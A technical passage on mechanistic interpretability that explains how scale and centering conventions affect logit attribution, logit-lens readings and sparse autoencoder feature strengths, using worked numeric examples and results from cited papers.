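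Centering does change the contributions of individual components. Each component loses its own part of $\bar u^\top x$, which may be large for one component and zero or negative for another. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, component A adds $(5,5,5)$ to their logits and component B adds $(2,0,-2)$. The logits are $(7,5,3)$ and the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A contributes more than B to the first token's logit, 5 compared with 2. Centering subtracts the average from each component's contributions, which leaves $(0,0,0)$ for A and $(2,0,-2)$ for B, so B now contributes more to the first token, 2 compared with 0.

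A third option is to subtract an average weighted by the model's probabilities. A's contribution is again zero, while B's weighted average is $0.867\times2-0.016\times2\approx1.70$, so B's contribution to the first token is $2-1.70=0.30$.

| Contribution to the first token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 2 |
| Minus the average over the vocabulary | 0 | 2 |
| Minus the probability-weighted average | 0 | 0.30 |
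| Compared with the second token | 0 | 2 |
| Compared with the third token | 0 | 4 |

Raw contributions measure how much each component added to the logit in a particular weight file. They are convention-dependent, because adding the same vector to every token's unembedding would change the raw contributions but not the probabilities. All the other rows are invariant. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) make the same point about logits in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Subtracting the average from a model's log probabilities gives the centered logits exactly. In the example, the log probabilities are $-0.14$, $-2.14$ and $-4.14$, and subtracting their average gives 2, 0 and $-2$. The probabilities don't determine the average of the raw logits, which is 5 here.

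The average over the vocabulary is the right baseline for asking whether a component favours a token over a typical vocabulary entry. According to TransformerLens, centering also makes researchers less likely to be misled by a component that adds the same amount to every logit. But a typical entry is a token the model has practically ruled out. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) found that in the language model Phi-4-mini, tokens with a probability below one in a million made up 98.75% of the vocabulary on average but received only 0.2% of the probability.

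The probability-weighted average suits a question about the token's probability. If we multiply a component's contributions $a_i$ by a strength $s$, then

$$\frac{d\log p_t}{ds}=a_t-\sum_i p_i\,a_i.$$

B's 0.30 is therefore the rate at which the first token's log probability rises with B's strength, measured at full strength. At zero strength, all three tokens are equally likely and the rate is 2, the same as B's centered contribution. Raising B from zero to full strength increases the log probability by 0.96, so removing B would lower it by the same amount.

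Kadav and colleagues provide evidence that probability-weighted error tracks changes in a model's output better than unweighted error. They rounded Phi's unembedding to 4 bits per weight, both as published and after subtracting four times the average token vector from every token's vector. With one rounding method, this shift roughly doubled the squared error in the logits, even after they subtracted the error's average over the vocabulary. The probability-weighted error fell by 72%, and the divergence from the original model's predictions fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.935 to 0.256.

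The weighted version has a weakness, which is that it approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 1. If B added $(6,0,-6)$ instead, the first token's probability would be 0.998 and B's contribution only 0.015, even though B would be three times as strong. For a similar reason, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits instead of probabilities, because gradients through the softmax vanish for confident predictions. The paper acknowledges that its logit-based method misses heads that suppress an answer.

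Comparing two tokens avoids the choice of average, because $(u_s-u_t)^\top x$ stays the same whatever vector we subtract from both $u_s$ and $u_t$. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) extends this to any weighted combination of logits whose weights sum to zero. The researcher still has to choose the comparison token, and B's contribution is 2 or 4 depending on that choice. But the choice is part of the question being asked, such as why a model answered "Paris" and not "Rome", and doesn't depend on how someone stored the weights.

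### How large the shared shift is

In trained models, the shared shift $\bar u^\top x$ can be far larger than the differences researchers want to explain. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) measured this shift on Wikipedia text. The table gives the 99th percentile of its absolute value.

| Model | Shared logit shift, 99th percentile |
|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 99.9 |
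| GPT-2 | 263.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 273.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 756.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.7 |

Centering did not change the perplexity of any of the seven models, so the raw contributions for some GPT-2 predictions include a shift of over 260 logits that has no effect on the probabilities. The size of the shift also varies about 30-fold between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, so comparing their raw contributions would mostly compare their shifts.

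Newer models have substantial average vectors too. Kadav and colleagues report that the average vector accounts for 3.4% of the squared weights in Gemma 3's unembedding, 14.2% in Qwen3.5's and 16.4% in Phi-4-mini's. The logit shift also depends on the angle between the average vector and the final activation, so it can't be calculated from these percentages alone.

Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute the average vector to the Adam optimizer, citing earlier work that traced it to Adam's running average of squared gradients. If they are right, a large shift is evidence about how the model was trained, as outlier coordinates are. Some developers also train with Z-loss, a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Shifting all logits by the same amount changes this penalty but not the ordinary training loss, so the raw level of a model's logits may reflect whether its developer used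 Z-loss.

Adding the same constant to every logit can affect published results when someone uses logits without a softmax. *Steering off Course* (2025) re-examined DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of a model's late and early layers to make its answers more factual. The original evaluation treated logit-like scores as log probabilities and summed them over each answer's tokens. All the scores were positive, so longer answers tended to win. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the paper found that adding a constant to a model's logits could raise or lower its results without using early layers. The most effective constant was 20, which adds 60 to the score of a three-token answer and 100 to that of a five-token one.

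In low-precision arithmetic, a large shift can also alter the probabilities. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and the rest to 128. The token with the larger logit has a probability of 0.142, but rounding 128.5 to 128 lowers it to 0.091. Centering the logits before rounding would help, because floating-point formats have finer steps near zero.

### Models that cap their logits

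Some models, including Gemma 2, apply a nonlinear cap before the softmax, replacing each logit $z$ with $k\tanh(z/k)$, where $k$ is typically 30. Adding the same constant to every logit after the cap doesn't change the output probabilities, but adding it before the cap can.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. The cap turns these into 22.85 and 21.96, a difference of 0.88, which gives the first token a probability of 0.71. If centering shifts the logits to 1 and $-1$ before the cap is applied, the cap barely changes them, so the difference stays at almost 2 and the probability becomes 0.88. The cap never reverses the order of two logits, so the tokens keep their ranking, but the model now computes a different function.

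Kadav and colleagues show how to keep centering exact. The software stores the average vector separately and adds $\bar u^\top x$ back to every logit just before the cap. On Gemma 4, this reproduced the original predictions up to rounding.

The cap also changes what attribution should count. Adding 5 to every logit has no effect in an ordinary model, but in a capped model it pushes the logits toward the flatter part of the curve and shrinks their differences, so a component that does this should get credit. The logits before the cap still divide exactly among the components. Near the current prediction, a component's effect is approximately its contribution multiplied by the slope of the cap, $1-\tanh^2(z/k)$, which is 0.42 at a logit of 30.

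### Which norm scale to use

Attribution as defined above divides every component by $\sigma(h)$, the scale from the full forward pass. Researchers call this freezing the scale. As *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes, freezing the scale makes the norm layer linear without changing the computed output, so contributions add up. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports an example where the contributions summed to 0.04 more than the exact logit difference of 4.31. The sum would be exact in perfect arithmetic, so a gap this small is probably due to rounding.

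The alternative is to remove a component and recompute the scale:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=U\,\mathrm{LN}(h)-U\,\mathrm{LN}(h-c).$$

A component's direct effect, measured by removing it and recomputing the scale, can have the opposite sign from its contribution with the scale frozen. In the three-coordinate example, the neuron contributes $+0.71$ with the scale frozen, but removing it raises the logit from 3.83 to 4.67, so its direct effect is about $-0.8$. The neuron increases the scale from 0.82 to 1.41, which shrinks the embedding's contribution from 3.67 to 2.12. This loss of 1.55 outweighs the 0.71 that the neuron adds.

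The logit lens also recomputes the normalization scale at each layer, so the change between two layers' readings need not match the contribution of the layer in between. Using the frozen final scale for an intermediate reading acts like a change of temperature. Logits of $(2,0,-2)$ might become $(1,0,-1)$, which lowers the top token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67 but keeps the order. The order can change if the norm has a bias, because the bias does not shrink with the other terms. If the bias adds $(0,1.5,0)$ to the logits, the first token ranks highest with the recomputed scale and the second with the frozen one.

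*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the two versions of attribution for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between them was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

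The team created that version by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, one norm layer at a time, and fine-tuning the model in between. An extra loss term encouraged residual vectors at different positions to have similar scales. Heimersheim had used an earlier form of the procedure on GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), and the new study extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. On web text, GPT-2 small without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original and 3.01 for a control that was fine-tuned for the same amount but kept LayerNorm. For GPT-2 XL, the largest model, the loss without LayerNorm was 0.03 higher than the control's.

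Removing LayerNorm produces a different model, so exact attributions for the new model do not correct those for the original. GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which earlier work linked to regulating how certain its predictions are, are inactive in the new models. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL also became extremely overconfident on a few sequences from the Pile, a large text collection. Its average loss on the Pile rose to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Attribution with a frozen scale misses this kind of effect, in which a component influences the output by changing the scale.

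Removing LayerNorm did not noticeably improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. This suggests that most of the method's error comes from something other than LayerNorm.

The choice of whether to freeze the scale also arises with gradients. Removing a component makes the norm layer amplify what remains, which partly makes up for the loss. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the scale $\sigma$ as a constant while computing gradients, because ordinary gradients include this compensation and so underestimate the component's importance. Freezing the scale makes sense if importance means what a component writes, but a prediction of what the model will do without the component should include the compensation.

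A frozen scale has little effect on the ranking of components at a single position, since it divides them all by the same number. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that the scale varies between generated tokens, so an average over many tokens gives more weight to those with a small $\sigma$. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) instead reports the scale as a separate factor. If the written signal doubles from 6 to 12 while $\sigma$ grows from 2 to 3, the logit difference rises from 3 to 4. It grows by a factor of about 1.33, which is the product of a factor of 2 from writing and a factor of about 0.67 from the scale.

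### Biases and average activations

The norm bias $\beta$ adds the same logits, $U\beta$, to every prediction. No head or MLP produces them, so it makes sense to list them separately, as with the 1 in the three-coordinate example. Folding moves them into a bias on the unembedding, and code that ignores this bias omits them.

Layers have their own output biases. The TransformerLens function `accumulated_bias` sums these up to any chosen layer, so an attribution can list them as a separate term. Moving the value biases out of the heads shifts part of each head's contribution to that term.

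Subtracting an average activation first changes what is measured. Suppose one component adds 4 to a token's logit on every text, while another adds 1 on average and 3 on the current text. Their raw contributions are 4 and 3, but after subtracting each component's average they are 0 and 2. The raw contributions account for the whole logit, while the adjusted ones account for how much higher it is on this text than usual.

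The result depends on which texts are used to compute the average, but not on the coordinate system chosen for the residual stream, because rotating the activations rotates their average in the same way. Value biases also cancel, regardless of where the software stores them. A report should state whether the researcher averaged the components' outputs before or after dividing by $\sigma$, because the two averages can differ.

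### Learned translators

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, passes the residual vector through a learned translator before applying the logit lens:

$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}}=U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final prediction. The matrix can correct for a rotation or stretching between that layer's activations and the last layer's. The vector can correct for a constant offset, so subtracting an average activation makes no difference after $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are refitted. Neither can correct for the choice between a frozen and a recomputed scale, because the ratio of the two scales varies with the input.

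The tuned lens measures how well an affine map can predict the final output from a layer's activations, while the logit lens shows what the output layer would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. A high tuned lens score can come from information that the model has not yet turned into a prediction, just as a probe can detect a property that the model never uses.

If the residual stream rotates by $Q$, the translator becomes $QA_\ell Q^\top$ and $Qb_\ell$. It is therefore covariant, so using it on another form of the model without conversion causes errors. The Tuned Lens documentation includes an instruction to turn off folding when loading GPT-2 through TransformerLens, because the tuned lens applies the final norm layer itself. However, its example leaves on the centering of writing weights, which is the older loader's default. A translator trained on published activations was fitted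 to inputs with a mean component, which centering removes. The final LayerNorm corrects for this only if $A_\ell$ maps the all-ones direction to a multiple of itself. Turning off this centering as well would avoid the problem.

| Choice | Kind of change | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Centering the unembedding | function-preserving, if nothing caps the logits | raw contributions |
| Folding the final gain and bias | function-preserving | nothing, if the calculation includes both |
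| Moving value biases | function-preserving | the split between heads and biases |
| Weighting the average by probability | different measurement | sizes and possibly ranks of contributions |
| Freezing or recomputing the scale | different measurement | sizes and signs of contributions |
| Subtracting an average activation | different measurement | which part of the logit gets explained |
| Adding a learned translator | different measurement | predictions at every intermediate layer |
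| Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning | different model | everything, usually slightly |

### Tests of logit-lens reliability

The logit lens tends to be least informative in early and middle layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied it to models that judge whether news is fake by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B. The study measured confidence both as the top token's probability over the full vocabulary and as a probability restricted to A and B, which depends only on the difference between their two logits. The two measures differed by at most about 0.05 on the large effects. They gave conflicting results for a small effect whose sign was uncertain, and the study draws no conclusion from that effect.

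A logit difference can still reflect a constant preference for one word. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested this with language models that receive image patches through an adapter. The score was how often "dog" had a higher logit than "cat" on patches showing a dog, minus how often it did on patches showing a cat. With the logit lens, the score was weak and unstable before about layer 50 and fell to zero near layer 25 and layers 41–43. In images that contained no dog, "dog" had a higher logit than "cat" on the cat patches until about layer 45.

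Centering the unembedding cannot remove such a preference, because it subtracts the same vector from both words' unembedding vectors. Subtracting an average activation might remove it, since the preference is similar across images. The study's score accounts for it by comparing dog patches with cat patches.

A Jacobian lens, which reads activations through the model's gradients, distinguished between dogs and cats from the first layer onward. The advantage did not carry over to three Qwen models of different sizes, where the Jacobian lens detected no comparable early signal and the logit lens gave the stronger signal in late layers.

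## Reading feature strengths from a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation vector by the strengths of learned features, rather than by token scores as the logit lens does. A researcher might report that a feature for French text has strength 3 on a certain token. That number depends on how the SAE splits scale between the weights that detect the feature and the weights that add it to the reconstruction. Different splits can reconstruct the activation equally well, so researchers add rules to choose one, and those rules can change which features the SAE learns.

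### One feature at two scales

An SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder adds the features back up. If feature $i$ has encoder weights $e_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, then

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^\top x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

A common training method minimises the average, over many activations $x$, of

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

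The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes strengths toward zero so that few features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

If we multiply $e_i$ and $b_i$ by a positive number $c$ and divide $d_i$ by $c$, the strength becomes $c f_i$ but the product $f_i d_i$ doesn't change. The algebra is the same as for a ReLU neuron, except that the language model's weights don't change here. For example, a feature with strength 3 and decoder norm 2 adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction, and so does the same feature with strength 6 and decoder norm 1.

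Raw strengths can rank features in the wrong order because they leave out decoder norm. Suppose feature A has strength 3 and decoder norm 2, while feature B has strength 4 and decoder norm 1. A contributes a vector of length 6 and B one of length 4. A longer contribution doesn't necessarily affect the model's output more, because later layers may barely respond to its direction. Ablating the feature can test its effect, and the result is the same however the contribution's length is divided between strength and decoder norm.

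The effect of a steering coefficient also depends on the decoder norm. Researchers steer a model by adding $\alpha d_i$ to its activations. With $\alpha=10$, the added vector has length 20 if the decoder norm is 2 and length 10 if it is 1. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the same coefficient may produce interventions of different strengths in two dictionaries. Their survey describes a benchmark for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward a chosen language, in which directions computed from the plain activations scored 84.5 and SAE-based directions scored 42.3. Both methods used strength 5, but at different layers (20 and 25), so the equal coefficients don't show that the interventions were equally strong.

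The length of the added vector is also better expressed as a percentage of the typical residual length than on its own. Residual vectors differ greatly in size between layers and models, and the overall scale of a model's residual stream is arbitrary. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) gives typical lengths of about 58 at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, 407 at layer 27 of the same model, and 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. A steering vector of length 5 would be about 9%, 1% and 79% of these lengths, respectively.

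In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared a fixed steering coefficient with one scaled to the size of the residual vector on Pythia-70M. Scaling gave the best average score from the language model that judged the outputs, but a fixed coefficient often produced more large changes. They used a fixed coefficient of 5 with unit-length decoder vectors for their main results.

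### What survives rescaling

The table assumes that we rescale features individually after training and convert any activation thresholds along with them.

| Quantity | After rescaling single features |
|---|---|
| Which features are active | same |
| Reconstruction | same |
| Strength × decoder norm | same |
| Strength as a share of the feature's own maximum | same |
| Effect of removing a feature | same |
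| Cosine between two decoder vectors | same |
| "Strength above 5" | changes |
| Features ranked by raw strength | changes |
| Effect of a steering coefficient of 10 | changes |
| Average strength compared between two dictionaries | changes |

The factor $c$ multiplies all of a feature's strengths equally, so the texts on which that feature is strongest also stay the same. Only comparing its strengths with a fixed number or with those of other features gives wrong results.

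For comparisons between dictionaries, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend recording the decoder norms, how the inputs were centered and normalized, whether strengths can be negative, and how a steering coefficient translates into a change in the activations. The decoder norms are enough to convert strengths between two scalings of one dictionary, but not between two separately trained dictionaries, which may have divided the same activations into different features.

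Strength times decoder norm can still depend on how the language model's weights are scaled. If a dictionary reconstructs the output of a norm layer, doubling the gain on one coordinate doubles that coordinate of every decoder vector. The model still computes the same function if the next layer's weights on that coordinate are halved, but some features' contributions grow more than others, so their ranking can change. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, rescaling can only change the lengths of all contributions by a common factor, so the ranking stays the same.

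### Why an L1 penalty needs a rule about scale

Rescaling a finished dictionary leaves its reconstructions unchanged, but during training the choice of scale affects the loss. A feature with strength 3 and decoder norm 2 adds $3\lambda$ to the loss through the sparsity penalty. If we divide its encoder weights and bias by 100 and multiply its decoder vector by 100, its strength falls to 0.03 and its penalty to $0.03\lambda$, with the same reconstruction. By repeating this rescaling, training could make the penalty almost vanish without making any feature inactive. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that other smooth substitutes for counting the active features have the same weakness.

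There are two standard repairs. One keeps every decoder vector at length 1. The other leaves the lengths free but weights the penalty by them:

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

The two have the same optima up to rescaling. To see this, take any dictionary and rescale each feature with $c=\|d_i\|$. The decoder vectors now have length 1, the strengths are $f_i\|d_i\|$, and the reconstruction is the same. The ordinary L1 penalty of the new dictionary equals the weighted penalty of the old one, so every dictionary has a unit-length version with the same loss. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same under both repairs. The best dictionaries under the weighted penalty are the best unit-length dictionaries and all their rescalings. (A feature whose decoder vector is zero contributes nothing, so we can set its encoder to zero and give it any unit vector.)

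A third repair, which Lu and colleagues also describe, adds a penalty $\lambda_2\|d_i\|^2$ on the decoder weights. It prevents the runaway scaling but has different optima. Let $m$ be a feature's average strength times its decoder norm $n$. The feature costs

$$\frac{\lambda m}{n}+\lambda_2n^2,$$

which is lowest at $n^3=\lambda m/(2\lambda_2)$. At that norm the cost is proportional to $m^{2/3}$. One feature with an average contribution of 2 then costs about 1.59 times as much as a feature with an average contribution of 1, so it is cheaper than two such features. Unlike the two standard repairs, this penalty favours concentrating the reconstruction in fewer features across the whole dataset.

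### Where the equivalent repairs differ in training

Two training procedures with the same optima can still end at different dictionaries. With unit-length decoders, the code resets each decoder vector to length 1 after every step. The part of the gradient that points along the vector would only change its length, so the code usually removes that part before the step. Adam's step can still point along the vector even when the gradient does not.

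He, Shu and colleagues (2024) let the decoder norms vary in *Llama Scope*, a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, because they suspect that removing part of the gradient adds noise to Adam's running averages and makes training less efficient. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also uses the norm-weighted penalty, which works with an ordinary optimizer.

Leaving decoder norms free also affects training, because a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. Llama Scope's decoder vectors start at length 0.5 in the smaller dictionaries and 0.25 in the larger ones, so at first a small Adam step turns them about two and four times as far, respectively, as it would turn a unit vector.

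### Shrinkage is not a scale convention

Even with unit-length decoders, an L1 penalty makes strengths too small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a single feature should have strength 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. Training minimises $(1-f)^2+f$, where $f$ is the learned strength. The minimum is at $f=\tfrac12$, so the SAE reconstructs half of the activation. This shrinkage changes the reconstruction, unlike a change of scale between encoder and decoder.

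Doubling the strength would correct this example, but no single factor works in general, because the penalty subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from every strength. If $\lambda = 1$ and the correct strengths on two inputs are 1 and 4, the SAE gives 0.5 and 3.5, and doubling them gives 1 and 7. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that training with the penalty can produce worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

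A Gated SAE uses one computation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strengths, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, it largely removed shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for comparable reconstruction.

### Choosing the strongest features

Another option, called TopK, is to drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation, setting the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. TopK avoids L1 shrinkage, and making every strength smaller no longer lowers the loss.

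However, TopK selects features by strength, so their relative scale affects the result. With $k=1$, the SAE would keep feature B from the earlier example, which has strength 4, and drop feature A. If we rewrote A with strength 6 and decoder norm 1, the SAE would keep A instead. Rescaling individual features of a TopK dictionary can therefore change both the active features and the reconstruction. Multiplying all strengths by the same positive factor and dividing all decoder vectors by it changes neither.

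In Llama Scope, He and colleagues avoid this by selecting the features with the largest product of strength and decoder norm. Feature A is then selected at either scale, so rescaling after training once again leaves the selection unchanged. When all decoder vectors have unit length, this rule selects the same features as ranking by strength alone.

Naihin and Stambler found that normalizing the decoder made little difference to the variance explained by a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens and lets some tokens use more than others. After a short training run on 5 million tokens, the SAE explained 55.0% to 55.8% of the variance whether the encoder, the decoder, both or neither had unit-length vectors. However, the variant they tested rescales each reconstruction to match the length of its input. This corrects errors in overall length that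 unconstrained vectors might otherwise cause, so the result may not carry over to ordinary TopK SAEs.

### Dividing all activations by a constant

Researchers often rescale activations before training so that one set of training settings works for several layers. Suppose we divide every activation by $s$ and keep unit-length decoders. The same reconstruction then needs strengths $f_i/s$, and the loss becomes

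$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{s^2}+\lambda\sum_i\frac{f_i}{s}
=\frac1{s^2}\Big(\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda s\sum_i f_i\Big).$$

The factor in front does not affect which dictionary is best, so dividing the activations by 10 has the same effect as making the penalty ten times as strong on the original activations. To keep the original balance, we have to divide $\lambda$ by 10 as well.

For example, with $\lambda=1$, a feature that should have strength 10 gets 9.5, a shrinkage of 5%. After we divide the activation by 10, the correct strength is 1 but the feature gets 0.5, which is 5 on the original scale, so the shrinkage is now 50%.

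This matters even if nobody rescales activations on purpose, because two equivalent forms of an RMSNorm model can have residual streams that differ by a factor of 2. Training with the same $\lambda$ on both would give dictionaries with different sparsity. Dividing the activations by their average length before training removes that difference. TopK training has no $\lambda$, and a common factor doesn't change which features are selected, although it can still affect how the optimizer behaves.

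### The Llama Scope conversion, step by step

Llama Scope combines a constant rescaling of the activations with free decoder norms, then undoes both after training. Each activation has $D=4{,}096$ coordinates, and the software multiplies it by

$$S=\frac{\sqrt D}{\mathbb E\|x\|},$$

which makes the average length 64. The accompanying text describes giving inputs a length of $\sqrt D$, which could suggest that every vector ends up equally long. The formula uses the average length, though, so longer activations remain longer.

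The first conversion lets the SAE accept original activations. For an ordinary SAE, it divides the encoder and decoder biases by $S$ and leaves the weight matrices unchanged. This divides all strengths and the reconstruction by $S$, which returns the reconstruction to the original scale.

The second conversion gives the decoder vectors length 1:

$$d_i\to\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|},\qquad e_i\to\|d_i\|\,e_i,\qquad b_i\to\|d_i\|\,b_i.$$

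All three formulas use the old decoder norm, so the code has to save it before overwriting $d_i$. Otherwise it would measure a norm of 1 and leave the encoder unchanged.

A small example has $S=0.5$, an original activation of $(4,0)$ and one feature. The decoder bias is zero.

| | Input | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Strength | Decoder vector | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
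| Input scaling undone | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | −2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Unit-length decoder | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | −4 | 4 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |

The same feature on the same token has a strength of 1, 2 or 4. With the mistake described above, the last row would have strength 2 and a reconstruction of $(2,0)$, half the correct value.

After training, Llama Scope also replaces TopK with a threshold chosen so that $k$ features are active on average. The threshold needs the same conversion as the strengths. For example, a cutoff of 1.5 on strength times decoder norm in the first row becomes 3 in the last row, and the feature exceeds both.

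### Dividing each activation by its own length

Gao and colleagues instead normalize each activation by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and then dividing the result by its own length. The second step turns both $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ into $(0.6,0.8)$, so the software can undo it only if it has stored the original length.

Removing these lengths from the residual stream would change what the model computes, because a vector's length determines how far a later addition can turn it. If we ignore gains, RMSNorm gives an MLP the same input for both vectors, so the MLP adds the same output to each, say $(5,0)$. The results, $(8,4)$ and $(35,40)$, point in different directions, and the next norm layer turns them into vectors proportional to $(0.89,0.45)$ and $(0.66,0.75)$.

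Training an SAE on normalized activations changes the objective from that of training on raw ones, even if the SAE stores each length and restores it after reconstruction. An error of length 1 in the original activation becomes a squared error of 0.01 if the activation has length 10 and 0.0001 if it has length 100, so long activations lose most of their influence on the dictionary.

Reconstruction scores change too. In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. If $w$ is that component's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the variance is

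$$u_{\text{total}}=w\,u_{\text{first}}+(1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}.$$

An SAE that reconstructs the first component well can score highly on explained variance even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

They also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries with and without normalizing each activation. One dictionary's unexplained share outside the first component was 10.9 times its total unexplained share on the original activations, but 1.03 times on the normalized ones. Researchers who report a reconstruction score therefore need to state whether they computed it on original or normalized activations.

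Papers can also define explained variance differently. Llama Scope divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation, while Brzozowski and Chung divide it by the squared distance from the mean activation. Suppose the mean activation has length 10, the total variance around it is 1, and the average squared error is 0.5. The first definition gives an explained variance of about 99.5%, and the second gives 50%.

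### Encoders that ignore most of the length

Naihin and Stambler moved the question of length from the input to the encoder. An ordinary encoder's dot product is

$$e_i^\top x=\|e_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(e_i,x).$$

Rescaling the feature can change $\|e_i\|$, but $\|x\|$ belongs to the token. A long activation can therefore activate a feature strongly even if it points only roughly in the feature's direction. They replaced the dot product with

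$$k_i\,\|x\|^{a_i}\cos(e_i,x),$$

where $k_i$ and $a_i$ are learned and $x$ is measured from the decoder bias. An exponent of 1 gives the usual dependence on length, and 0 removes it.

They trained both kinds of SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and unit-length decoders. Both explained about 77% of the variance. To test the features, they predicted labels, such as a text's language, from the single most useful feature for each label. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 0.667 with the dot product and 0.813 with the new score. The learned exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

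The ordinary dictionary had 55,789 features with no counterpart in the other one. The quarter of tokens with the longest activations accounted for 86% of these features' activity. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the features mostly detect length, which the model's layers discard before reading the residual stream. Length does affect later additions, as in the example with $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$, but in their test, swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

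In an early test at layer 27, an SAE that removed length entirely and used only the cosine explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features stopped activating within the first few thousand training steps. Because its decoder vectors had length 1, the feature strengths had to supply the scale of the activation. They were at most about 1, so 80 active features could not add up to activations with a typical length of 407.

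The new score's advantage in accuracy also varied. It was 3.4 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B, but the ordinary SAE did better by 3.5 points on sentiment in Qwen. The new score lost its advantage in deep layers of LayerNorm models. A language model judged about a fifth of the features interpretable with either score, so the new score did not make features easier to describe.

### Aligned training

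Brzozowski and Chung started from the dot product $e_i^\top d_i$, which they call the alignment score. It doesn't depend on a feature's scale, because the factor $c$ in the encoder cancels the factor $1/c$ in the decoder. If one feature without biases reconstructs an activation perfectly, its score must be 1, because the activation has to be a multiple of $d_i$, and the SAE returns that multiple only if $(e_i^\top d_i)\,d_i=d_i$.

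In standard SAEs, many scores are near 1 but many others are near 0. Features with higher scores were more likely to resemble a feature in another dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret automatically (0.32). Aligned training makes every score equal to 1 by learning an unrestricted vector $r_i$ and computing the encoder weights as

$$e_i=r_i+\frac{1-r_i^\top d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\,d_i.$$

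For $r_i=(1,3)$ and $d_i=(2,0)$, this gives $e_i=(0.5,3)$, whose dot product with $d_i$ is 1.

The constraint does not fix the scale, because $(1,6)$ and $(1,0)$ also have a dot product of 1. Aligned training therefore still needs the norm-weighted L1 penalty. In dictionaries with 4,096 features for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned training reduced the share of features that were never active from about 20% to nearly zero and improved reconstruction. On a test of removing spurious correlations from a classifier, standard training was still slightly better on Gemma when about 110 or fewer features were active.

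Dictionaries from different training runs also became more alike. Brzozowski and Chung list the free scale as one source of disagreement between runs, but they measure agreement by the cosine between decoder vectors, which ignores length. A difference in scale could therefore lower measured agreement only indirectly, by leading training to different directions.

### Features that change between training runs

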